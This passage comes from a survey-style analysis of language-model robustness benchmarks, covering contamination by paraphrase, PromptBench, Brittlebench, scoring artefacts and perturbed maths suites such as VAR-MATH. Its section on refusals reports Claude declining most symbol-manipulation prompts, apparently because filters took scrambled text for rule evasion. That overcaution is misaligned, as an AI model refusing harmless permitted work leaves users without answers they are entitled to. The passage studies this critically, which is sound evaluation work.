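Overlap tests look for exact runs of words, but a model can learn the answers from a paraphrase. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test items matched GPT-4 on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that such training could raise scores by up to 15% while evading every detection method they tested.

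Developers can train a model on test questions without meaning to, because they train on text written by other models, which may include reworded test questions. Exact matching can miss these rewordings, and it can also wrongly match two different multiple-choice questions because they list the same options.

Dekoninck and colleagues also point out that training on part of a test can improve a model's score on the rest of it. This undermines the estimated performance gain, which relies on the clean items to show how the model would have scored without exposure. If seeing 300 items raised accuracy on the other 900 from 65% to 68%, the estimated gain in the worked example would still be 2 points, although exposure had inflated the total score by more than 4.

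None of these experiments used ANLI, HANS, PAWS or AdvGLUE, so the size of the effect on adversarial sets is unknown.

### Telling memory from better reading

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) proposes rewording test questions. If a model relies on familiarity, its accuracy should fall as the wording moves away from the training text. This test is ambiguous on a robustness suite, because a model that has never seen the items but handles paraphrases poorly would also lose accuracy.

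A tester can separate a model's fragility from its prior exposure to the test by rewording new items as well. Suppose a model loses 10 points when the tester rewords old ANLI items and 3 when the tester does the same to newly written items of similar difficulty. The 3 points are a reasonable estimate of its fragility, and the other 7 suggest that it had already seen the old wording.

Edits that change the right answer test for memorisation more directly. In the invented bakery item, the Sunday closing contradicts the hypothesis that the shop sells bread every morning. If the passage says instead that the shop opens at eight on Sundays, the answer becomes "entailment", but a model that has memorised the item may still answer "contradiction".

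For HANS, a tester can put new nouns and verbs into the existing templates, then write new templates that test the same shortcut rules. A model that has memorised particular sentences should do worse with the new words, while one that was trained on the templates should handle new words but may fail on new templates, as BERT sometimes did after its extra training. If a model's improvement carries over to both, the model has probably learned something general.

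Known labelling errors can also expose memorisation, even in a model that returns only text. The expert who examined ANLI disagreed with the official label on about 26 development items in the third round. If a model reads well, its answers to these items should often differ from the official labels too. A model with a 50% chance of matching each label would match 20 or more of the 26 only about once in 200 tries. A score that high would therefore suggest that the model had learned the labels. However, the expert may have been wrong about a few items, and a model trained on the training split might have picked up the annotators' habits.

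Controlled training can show how much exposure to test items raises a model's score. *CoreEval* (2025) trained eight open models on test items with their labels. It reports one measure of improvement that combines memorisation with a better grasp of the task, and another meant to isolate exposure to the test set. A similar experiment with ANLI could train one copy of a model on the test items, another on the training split and a third on other inference data. Testing all three on old and newly written items would show which gains carry over to the new ones, but not what a closed model had seen.

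The most useful evidence for ranking frontier models would be their scores on an old ANLI round and on a new one written after their training data was collected. If one model leads on the old items but not on the new ones, its old lead may come from having seen those items in training. The scores themselves are unlikely to match across rounds, because crowd workers would now be trying to fool a much stronger model. Researchers have already tried a version of this comparison with regenerated mathematics problems, where a program can produce new items of similar difficulty and compute the answers.

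## Suites rebuilt around the prompt, from PromptBench to Brittlebench

The older suites alter or invent the text that a model has to judge. Since 2023, researchers have also built suites that alter the instruction or the whole prompt. These can test how a model responds to changes in its instructions, which the older suites couldn't do because a fine-tuned BERT received no instruction. Suites that also reword the questions make memorised text slightly less useful.

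### Attacks on the instruction

The first large suite of this kind was PromptBench, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in a paper later retitled *PromptRobust*. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) still uses the name PromptBench. The Zhu and colleagues who tested typos on GPT-5.4 are a different team.

The suite changes only the instruction, not the test items. In an invented example, "Decide whether the review is positive or negative" becomes "Decide whether the reveiw is positive or negative". One instruction serves a whole dataset, so a single edit can cause wrong answers on a thousand clean reviews. The attack programs, most of which AdvGLUE's builders had also used, search for the edit that causes the most errors across the dataset.

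| Level | What the attack does to the instruction | Average relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | Misspells words | 17–21% |
| Words | Replaces words with similar ones | 31–33% |
| Sentences | Adds a random string or a phrase such as "and true is true" | 11–12% |
| Meaning | Uses an instruction written in another language and translated into English | 22% |

The loss is a share of the clean score, like Liu and colleagues' drop rate.

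The team attacked five models on 13 datasets, covering tasks from sentiment to translation and mathematics. For each combination of model and dataset, they applied seven attacks to 12 instructions, producing 84 adversarial prompts. Two of the models gave meaningless output on four datasets each, and excluding those combinations left 57, with 4,788 prompts.

On PromptBench, Vicuna lost 69% of its performance on average, Llama 2 lost 51%, ChatGPT 18% and GPT-4 8%. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so PromptBench tested it with the prompts built against ChatGPT. This makes GPT-4's figure hard to compare with the rest, because attacks transferred poorly between the other models. Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, also lost 8%, but under attacks built against it.

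Many of Vicuna's replies on SST-2 most likely contained no usable label, so its result probably has little to do with understanding. It lost 83% of its accuracy, so even if it had started at 100%, it averaged at most 17% under attack, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

### Fifteen edits to the whole prompt

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests everyday noise rather than targeted attacks, and it alters the whole prompt, including the question, rather than just the instruction. The team, mostly at Meta, applied 15 edits to six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (general knowledge and science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The six include none of the old adversarial sets.

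The table shows how many points of accuracy six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families lost under each kind of edit when prompted without worked examples. Each range runs from the least affected model to the most affected.

| Kind of edit | Edits | Average loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-level | Typos, missing stop words (such as "the"), two kinds of extra space, merged words, split words | 1.6 to 4.3 |
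| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 2.4 to 6.4 |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase | 0.1 to 2.6 |
| Paraphrase | New words, new sentence structure, or free rewording | −1.8 to 0.2 |

Some single combinations were worse, losing around 12 points. Applying two edits in a row to MMLU questions reduced Qwen3-8B's performance by up to about 45%, and the order of the edits mattered. Paraphrases barely reduced performance, but GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

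Few of the edits seem to have changed the right answer. A language model checked 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost information needed to answer them, for example because a program had split a phrase such as "greater than".

### How an edit changes the ranking

To see whether edits change the order of the models, Romanou and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For K models, it is

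ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [K(K² − 1)]

where d is the number of places each model moves. In this invented example, line breaks around the prompt make models B and C swap places.

| Model | Original score | Rank | Score with line breaks | Rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 88 | 1 | 84 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 73 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 79 | 3 | 75 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 0 |

The squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If A and D had swapped instead, each would have moved three places, the squares would add up to 18, and ρ would be −0.8. The formula uses only the ranks, so the swap between B and C would lower ρ just as much if a single question had caused it.

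When prompts contained no worked examples, the average correlation between the six open models' original and altered rankings was 0.63 with line breaks, 0.67 with quotation marks, 0.82 with typos and 0.91 with spaces around punctuation. The rankings were steadier with worked examples, with correlations of 0.74 for line breaks and 0.96 for spaces around punctuation.

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models gives a rank correlation of 0.94. A correlation of 0.91 is therefore equivalent to between one and two such swaps per test. A correlation of 0.63 is equivalent to about six, or to one swap between models two or three places apart.

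Romanou and colleagues also report that a single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because any swap counts and several of the models were nearly tied. On the original prompts, the three smallest models averaged 46.9%, 47.6% and 48.7%, and the three largest were within 4 points of each other, so a small loss on one test could easily reorder either group. The paper doesn't estimate how often the order would change with a different sample of questions, which would show how much of the 63% is due to the edits. The rankings exclude the two commercial models in the study.

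### What share of the variation comes from the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. One comes from questions that are hard or easy in every version, and the other from questions whose result changes with the version. They record each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then calculate

total variance = variance of the question averages + average variance within each question

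Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each. It gets two questions right every time, one right twice and one always wrong. Its accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the third question's results vary between versions, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and averaging over all four questions gives 0.0625. The prompt's share of the total variance is 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%.

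In the study, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones, but these figures don't measure how much of a model's score depends on the prompt. When prompts included no worked examples, the edits lowered the open models' scores by only 1 to 3 points on average, because many answers changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

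The share can also mislead when comparing models. A model that gets a random 3% of its answers wrong has a share close to 100%, because no question is consistently hard for it, while a model that gets the same half of the questions wrong in every version has a share of 0. The figures for the commercial models may also be too high, because the team ran each version only once, so random changes in a model's answers count as effects of the prompt.

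MMLU and GPQA had the largest shares, over half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models are now equally competent and differ mainly in how they handle the wording. This may be right for MMLU, but GPQA's graduate-level questions are difficult for small open models. A model that doesn't know the answer may change its guess whenever the wording changes, which would also produce a high share.

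### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

The study includes two commercial models that were at or near the frontier when the team tested them. Both had to answer with only a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning. The table shows their average accuracy on the six tests under some of the edits.

| Version of the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 78.64 | 73.97 | 4.67 |
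| Typos | 74.36 | 64.65 | 9.71 |
| Missing stop words | 74.08 | 65.63 | 8.45 |
| Extra spaces between words | 72.15 | 69.47 | 2.68 |
| Merged words | 76.72 | 70.19 | 6.53 |
| Added persona | 77.68 | 69.96 | 7.72 |
| Quotation marks | 76.77 | 73.20 | 3.57 |
| New sentence structure | 78.26 | 68.31 | 9.95 |

Claude leads on the original prompts and on all 15 altered versions, and its lead grows on 13 of them. Brittlebench therefore separates these two models, at least in these settings. But the edits mostly widened a gap that the original prompts already showed.

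It is less certain that GPT-5 is the more fragile of the two. Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the six tests many times. The worst word-level edit lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points (95% interval 4.1 to 17.2) and Claude's by 6.5 points (4.2 to 10.1). These intervals overlap heavily, although directly comparing the two models' losses on each test would be more sensitive.

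GPT-5 also lost oddly similar amounts on ten very different edits, from spaces around punctuation to paraphrases. Each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, while padding hardly lowered it. Claude lost less than 2 points on nine of those ten. GPT-5 may be sensitive to any change inside the question, but something else about those runs, such as a different setting, could also have lowered all ten scores. Rerunning the original prompts would have helped rule out the second explanation.

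In the March 2026 version of the Brittlebench paper, Claude and GPT-5 both scored above the open models, the best of which reached 58.4% without worked examples. In a revised version, the open models could reason before answering, and Qwen3-32B's score on the original prompts rose from 54.8% to 81.5%. That is higher than the scores for Claude and GPT-5, which the team carried over unchanged. The order of commercial and open models in Brittlebench therefore depends on how each had to answer. The paper gives no scores for newer commercial models.

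### Written reasoning on Claude Opus 4.5

The team also asked Claude to write out its reasoning before it answered, and tested this with typos, missing stop words and extra spaces.

| | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| Written reasoning first | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.0 point on the original prompts and 1.4 on the altered ones, so it reduced the drop by only 0.4 points. With this many answers, the reduction is statistically significant but too small to matter much. Similarly, turning reasoning on didn't reduce GPT-5.4's average loss from typos.

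Romanou and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only when the edit hasn't damaged the reasoning itself. GPT-5 rated Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100 for quality, and the edits lowered the score by a little over 2 points. Reasoning with higher scores led to the right answer more often, but this is weak support for their explanation, because GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer and it could have marked reasoning down just for leading to a different one.

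Claude's baseline score without written reasoning is 92.00% in this analysis but 78.64% in the main results, on the same six tests. Part of the gap probably comes from averaging, since one figure pools all the questions and the other gives each test equal weight. This analysis also leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. The same three edits lower Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and 2.8 points here, so unreadable replies may account for some of its apparent fragility.

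### The case that prompt sensitivity is a scoring artefact

Hua and colleagues state this suspicion most strongly. Besides rigid answer matching, they blame likelihood scoring, the method Madaan and colleagues used on ANLI, in which the program takes the most probable answer without reading a reply. If a prompt leads the model to begin its reply with a full sentence, the probabilities of the letters A to D may be a poor indicator of the answer it would have given.

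They scored the models under each of their 12 prompt templates, first with the usual rules and then with a language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC's harder questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

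The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates. The first three rows cover the same four open models under both methods, and the last row covers all seven models in the study.

| Test | Usual scoring | Language model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH row supports the objection in another way. The scoring rules for MATH recognise equivalent expressions, and they produced rankings as steady as the judge's. Careful scoring therefore seems to matter more than whether rules or a judge is used.

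On GPQA, though, the rankings still changed considerably after the scoring improved. The paper's main correlation for GPQA with the judge is 0.90, but this includes three stronger commercial models, which raise the correlation without making the order of the other four more stable.

The same study provides the best evidence that some sensitivity is real. For each of six tests, people graded one model's replies to 50 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The figure was 48% for Gemma 2 on GPQA and 32% for GPT-4.1 mini on MATH. No parser was involved, and the models always output their most probable next word, so neither bad answer matching nor deliberate randomness explains these changes. Hua and colleagues treat the result as a sign of stability, which is fair for average accuracy but not for the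 answers to particular questions.

### Generated answers in SCORE

NVIDIA's *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) also finds sensitivity when models generate their answers instead of being scored by likelihood. It tested open instruction-tuned models with up to 405 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, AGIEval (a set of human exam questions) and MATH. It varied one thing at a time, using ten ordinary prompts, different orders for the answer options, or five random seeds with the prompt unchanged.

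Their consistency rate is the share of answer pairs that match. If nine of ten answers to a question agree, 36 of the 45 pairs match and the rate is 80%, whereas strict consistency would count the question as a failure.

Changing the prompt moved accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model. This range excludes one prompt that required a single-letter answer and sharply cut every model's accuracy. On the same test, Llama 3.1 405B led the 70-billion-parameter version by 1 point with one order of the answer options and by 12 with another, so testing with a single order could have made the models look nearly equal or far apart.

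This is evidence against a pure scoring artefact, but only some of the ten prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a model that does better when it reasons isn't necessarily fragile. A rule-based program also extracted the answers, so format errors could still affect the results. Models also vary when the prompt is unchanged but their word choice is random. In those runs, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency rate on MMLU-Pro was only 54.4% across the five seeds.

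### Two ways of scoring the same edits

The two versions of the Brittlebench paper provide an unplanned test of the objection, because they appear to score the open models differently. The March version used likelihood scoring, while the revised version lets models write freely before giving their answer inside a marked tag. If likelihood scoring had caused the sensitivity, the drops should have shrunk in the revised version.

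| Model, no worked examples | Loss to typos, March version | Loss to typos, revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 7.5 |

The score drops caused by typos grew for all six models in the revised version, perhaps partly because most of the models scored higher on the original prompts, so their scores had more room to fall. Either way, likelihood scoring can't be the main cause of the drops.

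Rigid matching is harder to rule out as an explanation. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in the revised version from 33.1% to 10.7%, and line breaks cut it to 12.8%. Both scores are below the roughly 25% that random guessing would give on four-option questions, so the model was probably leaving out the tag, which the program counted as a wrong answer.

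The team's tests with free-form answers have similar problems. Word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval's programming problems from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then wouldn't run. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B solved 53.8% of the unaltered problems, compared with more than 90% in the typo tests by the other Zhu and colleagues. Because the setup loses some 40 points before any edit, its results are a poor guide to the effect of the edits.

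A language model used as a judge avoids many of these errors but may also be sensitive to prompts. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that testers should measure this sensitivity rather than assume that switching to a judge adds no problems. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed which of two replies it usually preferred on two or three of ten questions, depending on the judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of software agents, warns that small changes in wording can shift their verdicts by 1 to 5 points. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier than either task, and Hua and colleagues got almost the same results on ARC when they replaced one judge with another. But even a 1-point shift matters when the models under test score within a point of each other.

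To rank frontier models with a suite like Brittlebench, a tester could record each reply as right, wrong or unreadable, and report the share of each for the original and altered prompts. If an edit mostly turns right answers into unreadable ones, the model has a formatting problem, which a clearer instruction or a better parser may fix. If it turns more right answers into wrong ones for one model than for another on the same questions, the suite has measured a difference in robustness.

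## Suites rebuilt on mathematics problems

School arithmetic leaves little room to tell strong models apart. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS 120B solved 94% of a set of GSM8K problems and 99% of the easier MultiArith set. Some suite builders have therefore moved to competition problems, which fewer models solve. These problems also need longer chains of reasoning, so a misreading has more chances to cause an error. Mathematics avoids much of the trouble with ANLI's labels because a problem normally has one right answer, and a program can often compute the new answer if the numbers change.

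### Same answer or new answer

The table shows an invented problem altered in four ways.

| Change | Text | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Omar packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each and gives away 5 candles. How many are left? | 43 |
| Reversed word order | left? are many How candles. 5 away gives and each candles 8 with boxes 6 packs Omar | 43 |
| Irrelevant fact | Omar packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each and gives away 5 candles. His sister owns 12 candlesticks. How many candles are left? | 43 |
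| New numbers | Omar packs 7 boxes with 9 candles each and gives away 4 candles. How many are left? | 59 |
| New condition | Omar packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each and gives away 5 candles from each box. How many are left? | 18 |

Only the reversed word order and the irrelevant fact are label-preserving perturbations, meaning they leave the correct answer unchanged. New numbers keep the method but change the answer, so a model that repeats a memorised "43" gets the problem wrong. The new condition changes both the method and the answer.

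Two suites from 2024, GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic, are based on GSM8K. GSM-Plus rewords problems and adds distractors as well as changing numbers, so the Llama 3 models' much lower scores on it don't show which kind of change caused the drop. GSM-Symbolic turns problems into templates that a program fills with new names and values. Barker and colleagues cite both suites as evidence that controlled variants can reveal failures that a fixed test misses.

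### Thirteen reversible transformations

The most thorough recent test of the answer-preserving design is *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which applies 13 transformations to the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition.

| Kind | Transformations |
| --- | --- |
| Substitution | Adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives; redefining words as their opposites; wrapping terms in symbols |
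| Interleaving | Mixing in a second problem by line, by word or by character |
| Reversal | Reversing the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters in each word |
| Grid | Writing the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in a "snake" that runs back and forth along rows or up and down columns |

The prompt explains the rule in plain English for every transformation except the double negation. Most of them require the model to restore the original text and then solve the problem. Golikov and colleagues wrote scripts to confirm that every transformation can be undone exactly, so the answer key stays valid. In Zhu and colleagues' typo tests, by contrast, a letter swap could permanently change a number in a GSM8K problem.

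They ran three commercial models eight times on each problem and five open models 16 times. The paper's text gives the average accuracy drop for five of the eight models, and its charts cover the other three (Nemotron-32B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and GPT-OSS 120B). Two versions of the paper give somewhat different figures. The figures in the first column come from an analysis of the 2024 problems.

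| Model | Average drop, 2024 problems | Average drop, other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47% | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B | 55% | 53% |

According to the abstract, the largest average loss among the open models is 54%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini are clearly more robust than Qwen3 and Nemotron-7B in both versions.

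Scores varied widely between transformations, which the averages don't show. Most models did fairly well on the substitutions, but Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-trained Llama scored 0% when the text was interleaved character by character or written in a zigzag. When the text snaked through a grid, Gemini scored 98% if the path ran along the rows and 65% if it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts.

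Golikov and colleagues interpret the open models' losses as fragile reasoning, but a model can also fail because it couldn't restore the text of a problem it would have solved easily. Tokens often cover several letters, so restoring text that a person could decode with pen and paper may be hard for a model. A model allowed to run code could undo most of the 13 rules with a short script. Asking each model only to write out the original problem would show how many of its failures happen when restoring the text.

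Some of the failures may also be due to the token limit, since replies that reached about 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so many of its replies probably reached the limit. A higher limit might not have helped, because Golikov and colleagues describe long, unproductive loops in several open models. Still, a reply cut off at the limit gives less information about a model's ability than a completed wrong answer.

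Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last, to study reasoning without the decoding step. All the open models did worse after solving other problems first, and the commercial models held up better. They think a model's earlier working draws attention away from the current problem. This seems reasonable, but the experiment measures how well a model handles a long context rather than its robustness to altered text, since the target problem's text is unchanged.

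### When a refusal counts as an error

Claude's accuracy dropped for a different reason. Golikov and colleagues report that it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and they attribute the drop to these refusals rather than to bad reasoning. They measure accuracy as the share of replies with a correct final answer, so a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer.

Counting refusals as wrong answers can produce a large drop in accuracy by itself. Suppose Claude solves 95% of the unaltered problems, refuses 44% of the altered prompts, and solves 95% of the rest. Its accuracy on altered prompts is 0.56 × 95%, or about 53%, a drop of about 42 points. This is almost exactly the drop reported for the 2024 problems, although in this example the alterations don't reduce Claude's accuracy on the problems it attempts. If the tester leaves out the refusals, the drop is zero.

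Leaving refusals out isn't entirely fair either, because Claude mostly refused the character-level transformations, which were also the hardest for other models. Its remaining prompts would be easier than average. A better comparison would score GPT-5.4 and Gemini on only the prompts that Claude answered, and report the refusal rate separately. The paper's accuracy chart shades refusals and failed answers the same way, so readers can't make this comparison from it.

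Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters mistake scrambled text for an attempt to get around its rules. A tester could check this hypothesis by scrambling a harmless sentence with no mathematics in it and asking Claude to restore it. If the hypothesis is right, Anthropic could remove most of the drop by adjusting a filter, without making Claude any better at reading or reasoning.

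The suite separates Claude from GPT-5.4 and Gemini mostly by how often the models refuse to answer. Refusals matter to a user who needs an answer, but very few users write their questions in a zigzag, so a high refusal rate on this suite is weak evidence of how Claude handles ordinary typos.

### What 60 problems can show

Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so the two years together have 60. For n problems with k attempts each, the standard error of a score is

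SE = √[ (B + W/k) / n ]

where B is the variance between problems (some are harder for the model than others) and W is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. At 90% accuracy, B and W add up to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If each accounts for half, eight attempts at 60 problems give √[(0.045 + 0.0056) / 60], or 2.9 points. With 30 problems, the error is 4.1 points.

By the unpaired formula, a tester could rule out chance only if two models scoring near 90% differed by about 8 points on 60 problems, or 11 on 30. The average drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini differ by 3 points in one version of the paper and by 5 in the other. These averages cover 13 transformations, which makes them less noisy than a single score, and a paired comparison would reduce the noise further. But every transformation uses the same few problems, so the averages alone are not enough to show that GPT-5.4 is more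 robust.

A single transformation could also explain most of the gap. If Gemini solved about 98% of the unaltered 2024 problems, the column-wise snake transformation lowered its accuracy by 33 points. Averaged over 13 transformations, that adds 2.5 points to its average drop, which is most of the 3-point difference from GPT-5.4. Someone who thinks this transformation is unrepresentative could reasonably call the two models equal.

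### New numbers in school arithmetic

Barker and colleagues automated the answer-changing design with a method they call numeric remapping. For the candle problem, a language model would first write the formula "boxes × candles per box − candles given away", and a program would check that the original numbers give 43. The model would then choose new numbers that make sense in the story and list the words to replace. The program would make the replacements and calculate the new answer.

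Replacing the quantities is the difficult part, because one can appear twice or be hidden in a phrase. In one GSM8K problem, a woman sells clips to 48 friends in April and "half as many" in May. If the divisor changes from 2 to 5, the phrase has to become "a fifth as many", because inserting a 5 would change the meaning. After strict automatic checks, Barker and colleagues kept only 39% of the GSM8K problems they tried to alter, compared with 94% from MAWPS and 96% from MultiArith, two simpler sets.

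The study tested three open models on altered versions of problems that GPT-OSS had solved. None of the three was a frontier model when the study appeared in June 2026.

| Model | Original GSM8K (2,000 problems) | New numbers (732 problems) | Difference | Reported drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3 | 87.8 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0 | 80.6 | 2.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4 | 74.2 | 7.2 | 25.8 |

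The reported drops are much larger than the differences because Barker and colleagues measured them from 100%. GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems, but the other two models may not have. If Gemma couldn't solve a problem in its original form, its failure on the altered version still counts towards its drop.

The difference column doesn't properly estimate the drop in accuracy, because the 732 problems are probably easier than the full 2,000. A fair comparison would use each model's accuracy on the original versions of the same 732 problems as the baseline. This applies even to GPT-OSS, which might not solve all the original versions again.

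Accuracy on the altered problems separates the models. DeepSeek-R1 leads Gemma by 6.4 points (2.9 standard errors), while its 1.6-point lead on the original problems is too small to distinguish from noise. GPT-OSS leads DeepSeek-R1 by 7.2 points (3.8 standard errors). But GPT-OSS also helped write the test. If it misread a problem when writing the formula, it might make the same mistake when solving the altered version and have its wrong answer marked correct.

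On the two simpler sets, the models solved 96.6% to 100% of the altered problems, and GPT-OSS solved all 570 from MultiArith. New numbers alone are therefore not much of an obstacle. GSM8K problems are longer and more varied, so a model has more chances to make a mistake, and the software has more chances to leave an old number in the text. Barker and colleagues relied on automatic checks and acknowledge that some flawed problems may have passed. Reading the 89 altered GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS missed would show how many were flawed.

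### New numbers in competition problems

Tests that change a problem's answer have also been run on stronger reasoning models. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) replaced the constants in competition problems with variables, derived a formula for each answer by hand, and generated up to five versions of each problem. In one problem, two cyclists set out towards each other from cities 45 miles apart at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and meet 27 miles from the first city. The template varies the speeds but keeps their sum at 30, so the arithmetic stays simple.

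Twenty-four of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 25 of the 30 from 2025 could be rewritten. The new sets have 126 and 130 questions, which fits five versions of each rewritten problem plus one unchanged copy of each of the others. The "loose" score is the average accuracy over all versions, and the "strict" score counts a problem only if the model solves every version.

| Model | 2024 original | 2024 loose | 2024 strict | 2025 original | 2025 loose | 2025 strict |
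| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini-high | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.1 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| Seed-Thinking v1.6 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 73.4 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 58.8 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score, but comparing it with the original score exaggerates the effect of new numbers. Occasional errors add up over five versions, as they do in consistency scores, so a model with a 95% chance of solving each version would have a strict score of 77%. The loose score is a fairer comparison, and on it the four models lost 3 to 7 points.

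Six models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 73% of their AIME 2025 score on the study's strict measure, which requires five correct answers in a row, but only about 14% on the loose one. Most of the headline 73% loss therefore comes from that requirement, although the 14% loss could still be a real weakness.

Changing the numbers in the problems hardly changed the ranking of the stronger models. On the 2025 problems, OpenAI's o4-mini-high led the next best model by 10.8 points on the originals, 11.3 on the loose score and 15.1 on the strict score. The strict-score lead amounts to between four and five problems out of 30, fewer than the six that a simple paired test requires for significance. The other three models are within 3 points of each other on every 2025 measure.

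Yao and colleagues report standard deviations of about 4 points for these strict scores. These cover only the noise in the models' answers, not the variation from the choice of problems, so the differences are less certain than the standard deviations suggest.

VAR-MATH opened a gap between the models on an easier competition, AMC 2023, where all four scored 100% on the 40 original problems. Their strict scores ranged from 93.4% for o4-mini-high to 98.8% for Seed-Thinking. That 5.4-point gap amounts to about two problems, so the new versions reduced the saturation but did not rank the models reliably.

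### Has the problem become harder?

If a model loses points after the numbers change, it may have relied on the old numbers, or the new ones may make the problem harder. Competition writers choose numbers that give neat solutions, and a replacement can turn a short calculation into a long one. Yao and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the new values, for instance to perfect squares in a problem that requires a square root. They didn't test whether people found the new versions harder, so some of the 3 to 7 point drop could still come from harder arithmetic.

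*MATH-Perturb*, presented in 2025, deliberately varies how much its alterations change a problem's difficulty. It has 279 simple and 279 hard alterations of the most difficult problems in the MATH dataset. The hard ones change a problem so that the familiar method may no longer work, as in the last row of the candle table. On these, accuracy fell by 16.49 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, equivalent to net losses of 46 and 36 problems out of 279. The difference of ten problems is little more than one standard error, so the drops don't show that either model is more robust.

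The study suggests that models apply a learned method without checking whether it still fits, and finds that showing them the original problem as a worked example makes this worse. The wrong answers can help distinguish this error from ordinary difficulty. If Omar gives away 5 candles from each box, a model that still answers "43" has probably followed the old method, while one that answers "20" has more likely set up the calculation correctly but made a slip.

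Edits can make a problem harder even when they don't change its answer. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts used their knowledge of mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions to edit olympiad problems without changing the answers. On one problem, GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy fell from 70% to 20% after these edits. If the model had ten attempts at each version, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and the organisers present the result as an example of what such edits can do. Removing a helpful convention may also give any solver, including a person, more to work out.

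### Public competitions and memorised answers

Using competition problems reintroduces contamination, because AIME problems and their answers are online. The answer-preserving design is more vulnerable to this because the original answer remains correct. A model that has memorised a problem may need to unscramble only part of it to recognise the rest. Some of the resilience that Golikov and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 and Gemini could therefore come from memorisation.

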